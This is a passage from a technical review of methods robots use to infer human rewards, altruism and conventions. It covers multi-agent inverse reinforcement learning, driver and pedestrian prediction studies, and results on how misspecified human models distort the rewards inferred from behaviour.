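The first four people have different patterns, so data from well-chosen situations can separate wants from at least some beliefs. Only the perverse person in the last row has the same pattern as someone else, and we exclude her by assumption.

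These situations still can't separate altruism from reliability. Someone with $\beta = 2$, $d = 2$, $c = 3$ and $L = 0.5$ behaves exactly like the hurried altruist in all three, and in any other situation that changes only $p$ or $c_R$. She minds waiting and collisions half as much as the hurried altruist does and gives the robot's losses half the weight, but she acts on her preferences twice as reliably. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates reliability and rewards together in zero-sum games, but only by assuming that the overall size of the reward weights is known.

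### The same people in different company

Experimenters usually can't armour a robot, and strangers won't meet one a hundred times. Villin and Dimitrakakis found a more natural source of variation in the different groups people spend time in, because each group presents a person with different behaviour to respond to.

In their model, an agent acts on its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level times the others' average intrinsic reward. Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so the model has to treat a collision, which depends on two agents' actions, as a state in which both then receive a penalty. Splitting the reward this way removes part of the ambiguity that Freihaut and Ramponi described.

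Observing people in one group leaves their intrinsic rewards ambiguous up to potential shaping, even if the observer already knows everyone's altruism level. Observing the same person in a second group can remove the ambiguity, because a false reward for her must then predict her behaviour with both sets of companions, and a shaping function that works with one set may fail with the other.

To state when this works, let $T_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person takes action $a$ and her companions follow their usual policies. Let $T'_a$ be the same table for her second group. With $m$ actions and $|S|$ states, the condition is

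$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1} & I-\gamma T'_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma T_{a_m} & I-\gamma T'_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank counts how many independent constraints the two groups put on the shaping functions. There are $2|S|$ unknown numbers, one for each state in each group, and a rank of $2|S|-1$ leaves only the harmless freedom to add a constant. If her companions behave the same in both groups, the two halves of the matrix are identical and the condition fails.

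The main theorem is that if every agent appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can determine all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For games with $n$ players, three groups drawn from $n + 1$ agents can be enough. For example, if three people work in pairs, the observer needs to watch all three pairs.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove this by showing that two adjustments fail to hide a small error in one person's altruism level. The error adds a term proportional to how well her companions are doing. Adjusting her own intrinsic reward would have to cancel that term in both groups, but the companions fare differently in each. If we rescale the companions' rewards instead, we wrongly predict how they behave in their own groups.

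The theorem needs one more condition than it states. Altruism enters the model through the companions' rewards, which the person can affect only by changing the state, so her companions must be better off in some states than in others for her altruism to show. In a game with a single state, she cannot change their rewards, so she behaves identically at every altruism level. Yet the rank condition holds, because the matrix has rank 1 and $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$.

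### Estimating altruism from recordings

The theorem assumes that the observer knows every policy exactly. For real recordings, which are finite, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods, both of which combine data from all the groups. The direct method works from rewards to behaviour:

1. Guess everyone's intrinsic rewards and altruism levels.
2. Compute the quantal response equilibrium of each group under that guess.
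3. Judge the guess by how probable it makes the recorded actions, then adjust it and repeat.

Computing an equilibrium for every guess is slow. The policy-first method avoids it:

1. Estimate from the recordings which policies each group could have been following.
2. Guess the rewards and altruism levels, and compute each agent's Boltzmann response $\sigma_i$ to the others' estimated policies.
3. Measure how far the estimated policies $\pi_i$ are from those responses, and give the guess a weight of $e^{-c\Delta}$, where $c$ is a constant.

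The distance they call the policy stability gap is

$$\Delta = \max_i \sum_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The gap is the divergence between policy and response, summed over all states, for whichever agent is furthest off. A gap of zero means that the group is exactly in equilibrium under the guessed rewards. The paper also tries a different gap, based on how much an agent could gain by changing its policy.

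The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents could form four different groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings, either all from one group or split among the four. Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the errors so that random guessing has an error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
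| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from changing policy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Haynam and colleagues' method | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5, so answering 0 for everyone would score about 0.5. By that standard, the policy-first method learned little about altruism from one group and a great deal from four. Its error on intrinsic rewards also fell to about a seventh of its one-group level. The direct method gained much less from additional groups because it was already accurate with one. The benefit of observing people in different groups therefore depends heavily on the method, at least in these games.

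The direct method also took 16 times as long as the policy-first method with four groups. In four-player games it was less robust, and it got worse with more recordings, perhaps because the equilibria became harder to fit. The policy-first method improved substantially with five groups in those games. Using more groups didn't always help, because the number of recordings was fixed and each group had fewer.

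### The kind chef who didn't help

Villin and Dimitrakakis then tried the policy-first method in a small version of Overcooked with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level the researchers set, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true reward.

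With recordings of all three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost exactly like one given the true rewards, at every altruism level. The error in the remaining chef's performance was 0.025, compared with 0.330 with recordings of only one pair and 0.450 for Haynam and colleagues' method. A behaviour clone, which has no altruism setting to adjust, had an error of 0.548.

Haynam and colleagues' method gave the most striking result. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the AI partner more altruistic, the chef did no better, and in some cases did worse. The partner was trying to help but had the wrong idea of what the chef wanted. This could easily happen with hostile demonstrators. If a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague, a method that can't distinguish spite from preference may infer that the chef likes standing there, and an altruistic partner will then make room for the chef to stand there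 more.

The errors in the altruism levels are less informative because the true levels were all close to zero. The policy-first method had an error of 0.008 with three pairs, and Haynam and colleagues' method had an error of 0.080. If random guessing means picking any level between −5 and 5, answering 0 for every chef would have given an error of about 0.0025, better than both. The failure was in estimating the chefs' intrinsic rewards, where the errors were 0.016 and 0.330, respectively.

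The comparison is somewhat uneven because Haynam and colleagues' method can't combine data from different groups and so used only one pair's data. Given only that pair's data, the policy-first method still served the chef better, with an error of 0.330 against 0.450.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but it is much less reasonable for a pedestrian and a delivery robot. Without this assumption, the armour test at the doorway fails, because an altruist who hasn't heard about the armour still goes 12% of the time, and the observer would mistake her for a selfish person who dreads collisions.

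They also assume that each agent's altruism level is the same towards everyone. The theorem relies heavily on this assumption because it compares one person's behavior across groups. Suppose a hurried person has an altruism level of 1 towards colleagues and 0 towards robots. At a doorway where the colleague or robot she meets would go half the time and lose 6 units in a collision, she goes 12% of the time when she meets a colleague and 73% when she meets a robot. A model with one fixed level has to predict the same rate for both. Given equal amounts of data and the correct $d$ and $c$, its estimate of her altruism level would be about 0.43, which is wrong for both. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the assumption can be relaxed, and suggest that future work let altruism depend on the situation.

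The model also assumes that everyone is equally reliable. Sharing a single $\beta$ keeps differences in altruism from being confused with differences in reliability, because changing $\beta$ rescales all the agents' rewards by the same factor and leaves their altruism levels unchanged. Real people may well differ in how carefully they act.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also write that a given set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium. This is wrong in general, but the error matters less than one might expect. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on the same idea, and both papers cite work by Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues. But *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) showed that learning leads to a unique equilibrium in networks of zero-sum games, a much narrower class. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) proves that in coordination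 games with two players and two actions, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only when there is enough noise. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) describes how the equilibria split in Chicken, the game that the doorway resembles. In the offices with opposite customs, for example, the same rewards and the same $\beta$ gave three equilibria.

The identification theorem still holds when there are several quantal response equilibria. Villin and Dimitrakakis's appendix proofs start from an observed equilibrium and work back to the rewards, using only the fact that each agent follows the Boltzmann formula given what the others do. This is true in every quantal response equilibrium.

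Having several equilibria can even help. In the leavers-first office, people leaving went 96% of the time while people entering went 15%. In the other office the figures were reversed. If we assume that people in both offices have the same rewards, that they are selfish and that $\beta = 1$, the behaviour of those leaving gives two equations:

$$d - 0.15\,c = 3.2 \qquad\qquad d - 0.96\,c = -1.7$$

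The solution is $d \approx 4$ and $c \approx 6$, the true values. Data from one office alone would also have fitted people who lose 3.2 units by waiting and don't mind collisions at all. So an observer who sees both conventions can show that people in the two offices want the same things, as long as their expectations of each other are accurate.

Multiple equilibria are a bigger problem for the direct method, because it has to compute an equilibrium from each guess at the rewards. If it tests the correct rewards for the leavers-first office but happens to compute the equilibrium in which everyone goes 60% of the time, the correct rewards will look like a poor fit. The policy-first method only checks whether each agent's policy is a sensible response to the others' policies, so it doesn't require knowing which convention a group has settled on.

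Its estimates still depend on choices that the data don't determine. In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the prior, the starting assumption about rewards before any recordings are analyzed. With a nearly uniform prior, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guessing. Both methods also performed poorly when the demonstrators behaved almost at random or almost perfectly.

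All the demonstrators were simulated and followed quantal response equilibria, as the theory requires. The policy-first method tolerates some departure from equilibrium, but Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their gaps capture the ways people are irrational. For example, the hurried selfish person who is mistakenly sure that the robot will go waits 88% of the time. A method that knows her $d$ and $c$, and assumes she knows the robot goes only half the time, would wrongly give her an altruism level of 1.

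## Which account predicts people better when the robot's behaviour changes

An explanation can fit every recording of people around a robot and still predict them badly when the robot starts to behave differently. A robot car choosing between cutting in and holding back has to predict what the driver beside it would do in each case, even if nobody has ever cut in on her.

Suppose the doorway robot has always gone half the time, and the hurried selfish person ($d = 4$, $c = 6$, $\beta = 1$) has gone 73% of the time. Engineers then make the robot more timid, so it goes only 10% of the time. Whether she still goes 73% of the time depends on what stays the same when the robot changes, and the four views disagree about this.

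### What stays the same

On the view that people want different things, the person's costs and altruism stay the same when the robot's behaviour changes. Once she knows about the change, $D = 4 - 0.1 \times 6 = 3.4$, so she goes 97% of the time.

On the view that people reason differently, she also keeps forming expectations in the same way, and they may change slowly. Suppose she expects the robot to do what it did on average over their last 20 meetings. After ten meetings with the timid robot, she expects it to go 30% of the time, and she goes 90% of the time herself. A level-1 person, who assumes the robot ignores her, never adjusts and still goes 13% of the time.

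On the convention view, a group keeps the pattern it has settled on unless a large enough disruption changes it. Suppose people and robots at a door are equally hurried and selfish, but people go first by custom, so that they go 96% of the time and the robot 15%. Engineers make the robot go 50% of the time for a while, and people drop to 73%. When the engineers let the robot respond to people again, it goes 40% of the time, people respond by going 83% of the time, and the old custom returns. If the engineers had made the robot go 70% of the time, people would have dropped to 45%, the robot would have responded by going 79% of the time, and the custom would have reversed permanently. The custom reverses if the engineers set the robot's rate above 60%. To predict what people will do after the engineers intervene, we need to know the group's history as well as everyone's rewards.

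Methods that don't infer rewards don't depend on the causes of people's behaviour staying the same. A neural network that takes the robot's movements as input depends only on people responding to each movement as they did in the recordings. It can predict how people will treat a timid robot if the recordings include timid robots, or timid drivers who moved the same way, but otherwise its prediction is a guess.

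### Reproducing recorded lane changes

An inferred reward should at least reproduce the behaviour it came from, before anyone changes the robot. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, ran this check on a driver model from a well-known robot-car controller by Sadigh and colleagues. (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink later built the model of merging drivers with risk thresholds.)

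They took 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and fitted a separate reward function to each. Each function had four features: keeping to a preferred speed, staying in the middle of the lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other cars. The fitting failed for 2,302. They used each of the remaining 3,279 reward functions to simulate a driver in the scene it was fitted to, and gave the driver perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

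| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Hit another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the real drivers had crashed or left the road. Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the simulated collisions to the feature for keeping away from other cars, which measured danger by distance alone. A driver who pulls out to overtake gets close to the cars in the left lane, so the only way to explain her move is to give that feature a low weight. A simulated driver with a low weight still has no reason to move closer to the cars on the left. It stays behind the slower car and then hits it, because the low weight makes the penalty for a collision small.

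The simulated drivers that did change lane left less time before a collision than people did. At the lane change, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for them and 0.19 for people, which corresponds to about two and five seconds before impact, respectively.

The test was harsh in some ways, because each simulated driver learned from a single lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which is too short for it to gain anything by overtaking. Siebinga and colleagues argue that more data would help only slightly because the features were the main problem, and they suggest replacing distance with time to collision. Their result is strong evidence against this reward function but only weak evidence against inferring rewards in general. Still, researchers have used similar features in many other models, and a robot using this reward function would predict drivers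 badly even if its own behaviour never changed.

### Altruism that changes within a merge

Letting drivers differ in what they want can improve forecasts. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, predicted 92 recorded merges into congested traffic on an American highway. Their method estimates each driver's social value orientation, the angle that weighs others' reward against one's own, while the merge is under way:

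1. Learn the drivers' basic rewards from highway recordings by IRL.
2. For each of several candidate angles, compute the Nash equilibrium and the path that the driver would take in it.
3. Compare these paths with what the driver has done so far. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Predict the rest of the merge using the most likely angle, and repeat as new observations arrive.

They compared this with a baseline that treats other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. With the baseline's squared error in position set to 1, modelling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers gave an error of 0.947. Giving each driver the best constant angle for the interaction reduced the error to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it to 0.753. Modelling the merge as a game therefore accounted for only 5 points of the 25-point reduction in error, and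 the rest came from letting the drivers' angles differ and change.

The angle is hard to treat as a fixed preference because it changes during an interaction. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the through lane looked selfish after two seconds, when she left too small a gap. After five seconds she dropped back to let the other car in, and her estimated angle became more cooperative. Once the car had merged, she closed the gap and looked selfish again. Her altruism would have had to change twice within one merge to explain this. She may instead have realised that the other driver was determined to merge, or followed a custom of letting one car in. These explanations fit the recorded path equally well, but they predict different responses to a robot that merges more forcefully.

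Merging drivers also had more competitive angles than drivers already in the lane, a statistically significant difference. Most drivers are in both positions at some point, so a driver who seems competitive on the slip road may seem considerate once she is in the lane. A robot that learned her angle in one position could mispredict her behaviour in the other.

The method also needs the interaction to be under way. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor until the cars began to affect each other, and it drifted away from the true value afterwards. Schwarting and colleagues' recordings included no robot, so their 25% improvement is in predicting how people behave around other people.

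### Pedestrians in dense crowds

The more people affect each other, the more a method should gain from modelling their interaction. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) tested this on recordings of real pedestrians in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*. Single-agent maximum entropy IRL fits one reward function to everyone, while their multi-agent version gives each pedestrian separate weights on reaching the goal, keeping away from others and avoiding effort. It updates one pedestrian's weights at a time, using Ziebart and colleagues' update rule, and solves the game again after each update to predict how everyone would walk.

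They recorded a busy junction on a university campus, where people squeezed past each other between classes. Paths there varied much more than in two standard driving datasets, with an entropy of 1.06 bits compared with 0.34 and 0.48. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. The middle column averages the results from five older and sparser recordings.

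| Method | Sparser recordings | Dense junction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent IRL | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Multi-agent IRL | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Trajectron++ (neural network) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Expert-Goals (neural network) | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The two neural networks, which predict paths without inferring rewards, were slightly more accurate than multi-agent IRL in the sparser recordings and slightly less accurate at the dense junction. We would expect this if inferring rewards helps most when people constantly have to react to each other, but the differences are only about 3 centimetres.

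Multi-agent IRL should have a larger advantage over single-agent IRL in dense crowds, where interaction should matter more, but the results show the opposite. The abstract reports a more than twofold advantage at the dense junction, but the errors in the table are 35% lower. The twofold advantage appears in the sparser recordings. One reward function for everyone may predict poorly there for reasons other than interaction, such as differences between individual walkers.

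The way Chandra and colleagues prepared the dense data also weakens the result. After cleaning the recordings, they had 20 walks, five in each of four directions, and they combined these three at a time into 500 scenes. Many of the pedestrians in a scene probably never met, so they couldn't have reacted to each other. The same walk can appear in both the training and the test scenes. As with replayed traffic, no prediction in this test could change what anyone did next.

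### A simulated driver who makes room

Researchers have mostly used simulated people to compare methods when the robot does something new. The clearest comparison is *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019). In it, a robot car comes up behind a slower car on a simulated road. The robot's best plan is to edge close enough that the other driver moves over, so it has to predict how she will react as it gets closer.

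One version of the robot infers the driver's reward by IRL and predicts that she will do whatever is best for her given the robot's plan. A second trains a neural network to predict her movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both use these predictions to plan the robot's path. A third version learns a driving policy by trial and error, without predicting the driver. It performed worse than the other two, even though it needed several orders of magnitude more data.

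With a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the IRL method assumed, the reward-based robot needed a small number of demonstrations to learn how to make her move over. The network never learned this from the same demonstrations. The demonstrations showed the driver responding to a car that followed various fixed paths, and once the robot planned with the network's predictions, it drove in ways they didn't cover. Errors then build up, as they can in behaviour cloning. A network with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on recorded data can accumulate errors proportional to $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

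The network did nearly as well as the reward-based method when the robot kept collecting new data as its own driving changed, but it needed about a hundred times as much data. A real robot car would have to collect that data by driving among other drivers while its predictions were still poor.

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver so that the assumptions behind the reward-based method were wrong. The reward-based robot still did better than the network when she had a blind spot or disliked having cars in her blind spot. The network began to do better after 900 samples when she cared more about cars in some directions than in others, and after 500 when she planned only one step ahead. The network did much better with a driver who panicked and stopped whenever a car came too close behind.

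They also trained both methods on the original driver and tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. The reward-based robot did better with every altered driver, including those with whom the network would have done better if retrained. In this unfamiliar situation, an incorrect theory of the driver was evidently more useful than a flexible model trained on the original driver.

In a revised version of the paper, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion about large amounts of data. They replaced the task because most wrong predictions in the original one still led the robot to the right plan. In the new task, the robot starts ahead of the human driver, with slow trucks blocking its lane and the lane to its right. It does best by merging into the left lane in front of her, which works only if she slows down.

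Both methods began with data from the driver alone on the road. The reward-based robot merged in front of her from the start. Its data contained no examples of her reacting to another car, but its model included a penalty for being close to one, so it predicted that she would brake. The network's data contained no evidence that the robot could influence her, so the robot using the network waited for her to pass.

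Further practice didn't help the network. The robot kept waiting, so the new data never showed the driver making room, and waiting still looked best. The network matched the reward-based method only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a robot that already knew the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

This time the network didn't overtake the reward-based method when the driver broke that method's assumptions. But both versions of the paper measure the robot's reward, not the accuracy of its predictions, and in this case less accurate predictions led to more reward. The reward-based method wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver, who wanted to stay in front of robot cars, would slow down a lot. The robot therefore merged, which turned out well in the long run. A robot with more accurate predictions held back, because it planned only a few steps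 ahead and didn't account for the later benefit. Swamy and colleagues still expect networks to do better on average, given enough data of the right kind.

The simulated drivers also bias the experiments towards the reward view. All but the most erratic of them maximise a reward function that stays the same when the robot changes, so the experiments assume what would have to be shown about people. The original driver judges danger by her distance from the other car, a measure much like the feature that failed on German motorways.

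### Real drivers and three kinds of robot car

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which fifty licensed drivers from New York wore virtual-reality headsets and met robot cars at a junction with yield signs. The robot car matched the driver's speed on the approach, so that both arrived at about the same time. One type of robot car always yielded, one never did, and one decided using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

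The table shows how often the human went first, worked out from the published trial counts.

| Robot car | Human had right of way | Robot had right of way | Right of way unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 61 of 75 (81%) | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 52 of 75 (69%) | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Never yields | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

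A forecast based only on the human-like car would have been badly wrong about the car that never yields. Some of the difference is mechanical, because a driver can hardly go first if the other car doesn't stop. The trials with the car that always yields are better evidence about people. That car was programmed to give way, but it went first in 48 of 199 trials, so in those trials the driver must have hesitated long enough for it to move off again. A driver who knew the car would wait and only wanted to get across would have had little reason to hesitate, so expectations or manners probably played a part.

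How much the right-of-way convention influenced people depended on the robot. Right of way changed how often people went first by 24 percentage points with the human-like car, 9 with the car that always yields and 1 with the car that never yields. Part of the 24-point change presumably comes from the human-like car's own behaviour, since it had learned from drivers who respect right of way. But the pattern fits the idea that people follow a convention when they can expect the other side to follow it too.

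Broaddus and colleagues didn't infer rewards. They predicted each driver's acceleration and braking $u_h$ as a weighted sum of both cars' recent positions:

$$u_h[t] = w_h^\top x_h[t] + w_{av}^\top x_{av}[t] + b$$

Here $x_h$ and $x_{av}$ contain the positions of the human's car and the robot car over three seconds. This period ends half a second before the driver acts, to allow for her reaction time. The weights $w_h$ and $w_{av}$ and the constant $b$ come from ordinary regression. The resulting response maps show whether drivers would brake or accelerate for each position of the robot car. At one junction layout, drivers who went second braked when a yielding or human-like car was close, but accelerated behind the car that never yields, because it would soon be out of the way.

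The researchers fitted separate weights for each type of robot car, each layout and each order of crossing. The weights differed between types, so a single linear rule for reacting to another car's position didn't work across them. A nonlinear rule might have, since drivers could see differences in the cars' movements that a weighted sum of positions can't capture. The fit is only modest evidence for the method. All the average squared errors were below 1 on a scale where the worst possible is 4, but always predicting that the driver would neither brake nor accelerate would also have given an error of at most 1.

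Nobody has used these trials to test whether a model fitted to one type of robot car predicts how people treat another. To test the reward view directly against prediction without rewards, a researcher could infer rewards from the encounters with the human-like car, train a network on the same encounters, and compare how well the two models predict what drivers did with the other two cars.

General-purpose language models can also be used to predict people without inferring rewards, and they need no traffic recordings from the situation at hand. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) had two such models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, control a car in a simplified merge and compared them with human drivers. People were more likely to merge first when they were on course to arrive further ahead. Both models reproduced this tendency, and o3 matched its strength. For the same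 projected lead, people were less likely to go first if they were the faster driver, and neither model reproduced that effect. Both cars helped to resolve the conflict in 94.5% of o3's merges, which also differed from the human data. Newer models may do better. However, the experiment varied only the cars' starting positions and speeds, so it did not test whether language models can predict how people respond when a robot's policy changes.

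Few tests so far combine real people, a robot that reacts to them and deliberate changes in the robot's behaviour. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, reviewed how researchers evaluate robot cars that plan around human drivers. Most evaluations use simulated drivers or replayed recordings, and those with real people are often small. The original test of Sadigh and colleagues' controller had eight participants, and one of the most thorough later studies had 24, who each met the robot car three times. Studies that closely examine human reactions mostly use cars with pre-programmed movements, like two of the three types in the New York experiment.

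Scarì and colleagues had people merge with Sadigh's controller in a driving simulator and used merges between two human drivers as the baseline. They measured perceived safety, workload, merging success and how people rated the other car's driving. This design can show how drivers' experience with one robot differs from that with other people, but it doesn't test which theory of those drivers would have predicted the difference.

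### Data, unfamiliar robots and crowding

Reward inference needs less data because the researcher specifies part of the reward in advance, such as a penalty for being close to another car. That penalty helped the robot in the simulated merge but led simulated drivers to crash on German motorways, so needing less data is useful only if the researcher chooses suitable features.

This trade-off matters more when the robot is unfamiliar. A network has little relevant data when the robot does something that nobody did in the recordings, and the robot may never collect the missing data if it acts on the network's predictions. A reward function always gives a prediction for the new situation, though it may be wrong. The case for using a reward function is strongest when the robot is about to change its behaviour, few relevant recordings exist, and researchers have already checked the features against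 real people in that task. The case is much weaker in familiar traffic with plentiful recordings.

The evidence on crowding is limited. A better test than the one at the campus junction would use people who were actually reacting to each other and vary how crowded the same place was.

None of these experiments tests the convention view's most distinctive prediction, that a temporary change in the robot can have a permanent effect. To test it, researchers would have to make a robot pushier for some weeks in a building where people meet it every day, then restore its old way of responding to them. They would also need a similar building where the robots were never made pushier. If people in the first building still held back long after they had learned that the robot was responding to them again, while the robots in the second building still waited for everyone, rewards alone could not explain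 the difference.

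## What a robot loses when it misreads people, and how it can guard against that

A robot can misread someone without losing anything. The doorway robot loses 2 units by waiting and 6 in a collision, so it should go whenever the person goes less than a third of the time. If it expects her to go 12% of the time and she actually goes 30% of the time, it still makes the right choice. But if she goes 73% of the time, it loses an average of 4.4 units per meeting instead of the 2 it would lose by waiting, and she suffers the collisions too. The opposite mistake causes a smaller loss, because a robot that expects 73% when the true rate is 12% waits and loses 2 units instead of an average of 0.7.

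*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) measured how much a robot car could gain from understanding other drivers while changing lanes on a simulated freeway. A planner that knew every driver's internal state, such as how aggressive she was, did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. The difference is the most that inferring those states could gain in this simulation. The simulated drivers all followed one simple model with different settings, so a planner that knew the settings could not be wrong about the drivers, whereas with real people the model itself can be wrong.

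### How small errors in the human model grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a slightly wrong model of how people choose can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any recordings and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like in every situation. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

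The proof relies on a very odd person. Suppose the recordings show a driver going exactly 31.4159 km/h. If she wanted one particular thing, she would choose speeds extremely close to that number a billion times more often than the model predicts. That range is so narrow that her overall behaviour would hardly differ from the model's predictions. But the recording is then overwhelming evidence that she wants that thing, and a robot that uses the assumed model would miss it.

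Real people are unlikely to have quirks centred on whatever numbers a researcher happened to record. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as someone's liking for a thing grows, an action that has become less attractive to her never becomes more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected error in the reward parameters $\theta$ has a limit:

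$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{m}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the person's true reward parameters and policy, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed policy. The constant $m$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the limit.

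The limit can still be loose. At the doorway with $\beta = 1$ and only the cost of waiting unknown, $m$ is the smallest value of $P(\text{go}) \times P(\text{wait})$ over all the costs we consider possible. If people would go between 12% and 88% of the time across those costs, $2/m$ is about 19. If the range is 2% to 98%, it is about 100. The guarantee is weakest where people might act almost the same way every time, as they do under a strong convention.

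Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' behaviour into the assumed model, the inferred landing place came closer to the true one. Small errors in the model never produced large errors in the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers improved the model with a copy of the behaviour it had to explain.

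*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mismatches each standard model tolerates when data is unlimited. One such model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who balances reward against keeping her choices varied.

| Model the robot assumes | It learns which policies are best for the person if she | It ranks all policies correctly if she |
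|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | follows the Boltzmann formula with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | follows this model with any weight on variety |
| Perfect optimality | fits the model exactly | (no guarantee) |

The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates many patterns of error, as long as people still choose the best action most often. That condition failed when Kwon and colleagues asked people about a yellow light, and most chose the option with the lower expected reward.

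None of the three models tolerates a mistake about what actions lead to or how much the person discounts later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then asked whether a small mistake of this kind does only small damage. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance they consider very large.

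Suppose, for example, that the woman walking through the lobby gains 500 units when she steps into the doorway and loses 500 when she steps out. If she doesn't discount later rewards, the two amounts cancel. An observer who assumes that she discounts each later step by 1% values the loss at only 495, and so thinks she gains 5 units by passing through. That is more than the hurried person loses by waiting. Few people would have such large cancelling rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions might restore a guarantee, provided that the true one isn't excluded.

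They also proved that an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can move the inferred reward almost the whole length of the scale. At the doorway, someone with $D = 0.01$ goes 50.25% of the time and someone with $D = -0.01$ goes 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between them is 1. But the scale ignores how much either person would lose if a robot confused them, which at this door is only 0.01 units. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can be very close by the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used and still rank policies in opposite orders.

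The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that the average error is limited for people who meet a condition, while Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee covers everyone. Data from ten players of one game can't show how often real people fall into the bad cases.

### When mistakes reveal what people want

A robot can learn more about what a person wants if she sometimes makes mistakes than if she always chooses the best action. Suppose someone at the doorway loses 4 units by waiting and expects the robot to go half the time. If she always chooses the best action, she goes whether she would lose 1 unit or 7 in a collision, so the robot can't learn which by watching her. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, she goes 97% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

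In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how well a robot could infer the rewards of eight kinds of imperfect planner, including shortsighted and overoptimistic ones. They used 20 small random tasks, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the robot a correct model of the planner. After observing 30 steps, the robot learned more about the reward from seven of the eight kinds than from a perfect planner. The exception was the planner with a distorted sense of gains and losses. For these comparisons, the researchers set each bias to the level that revealed the most about the reward, and many other levels made inference harder.

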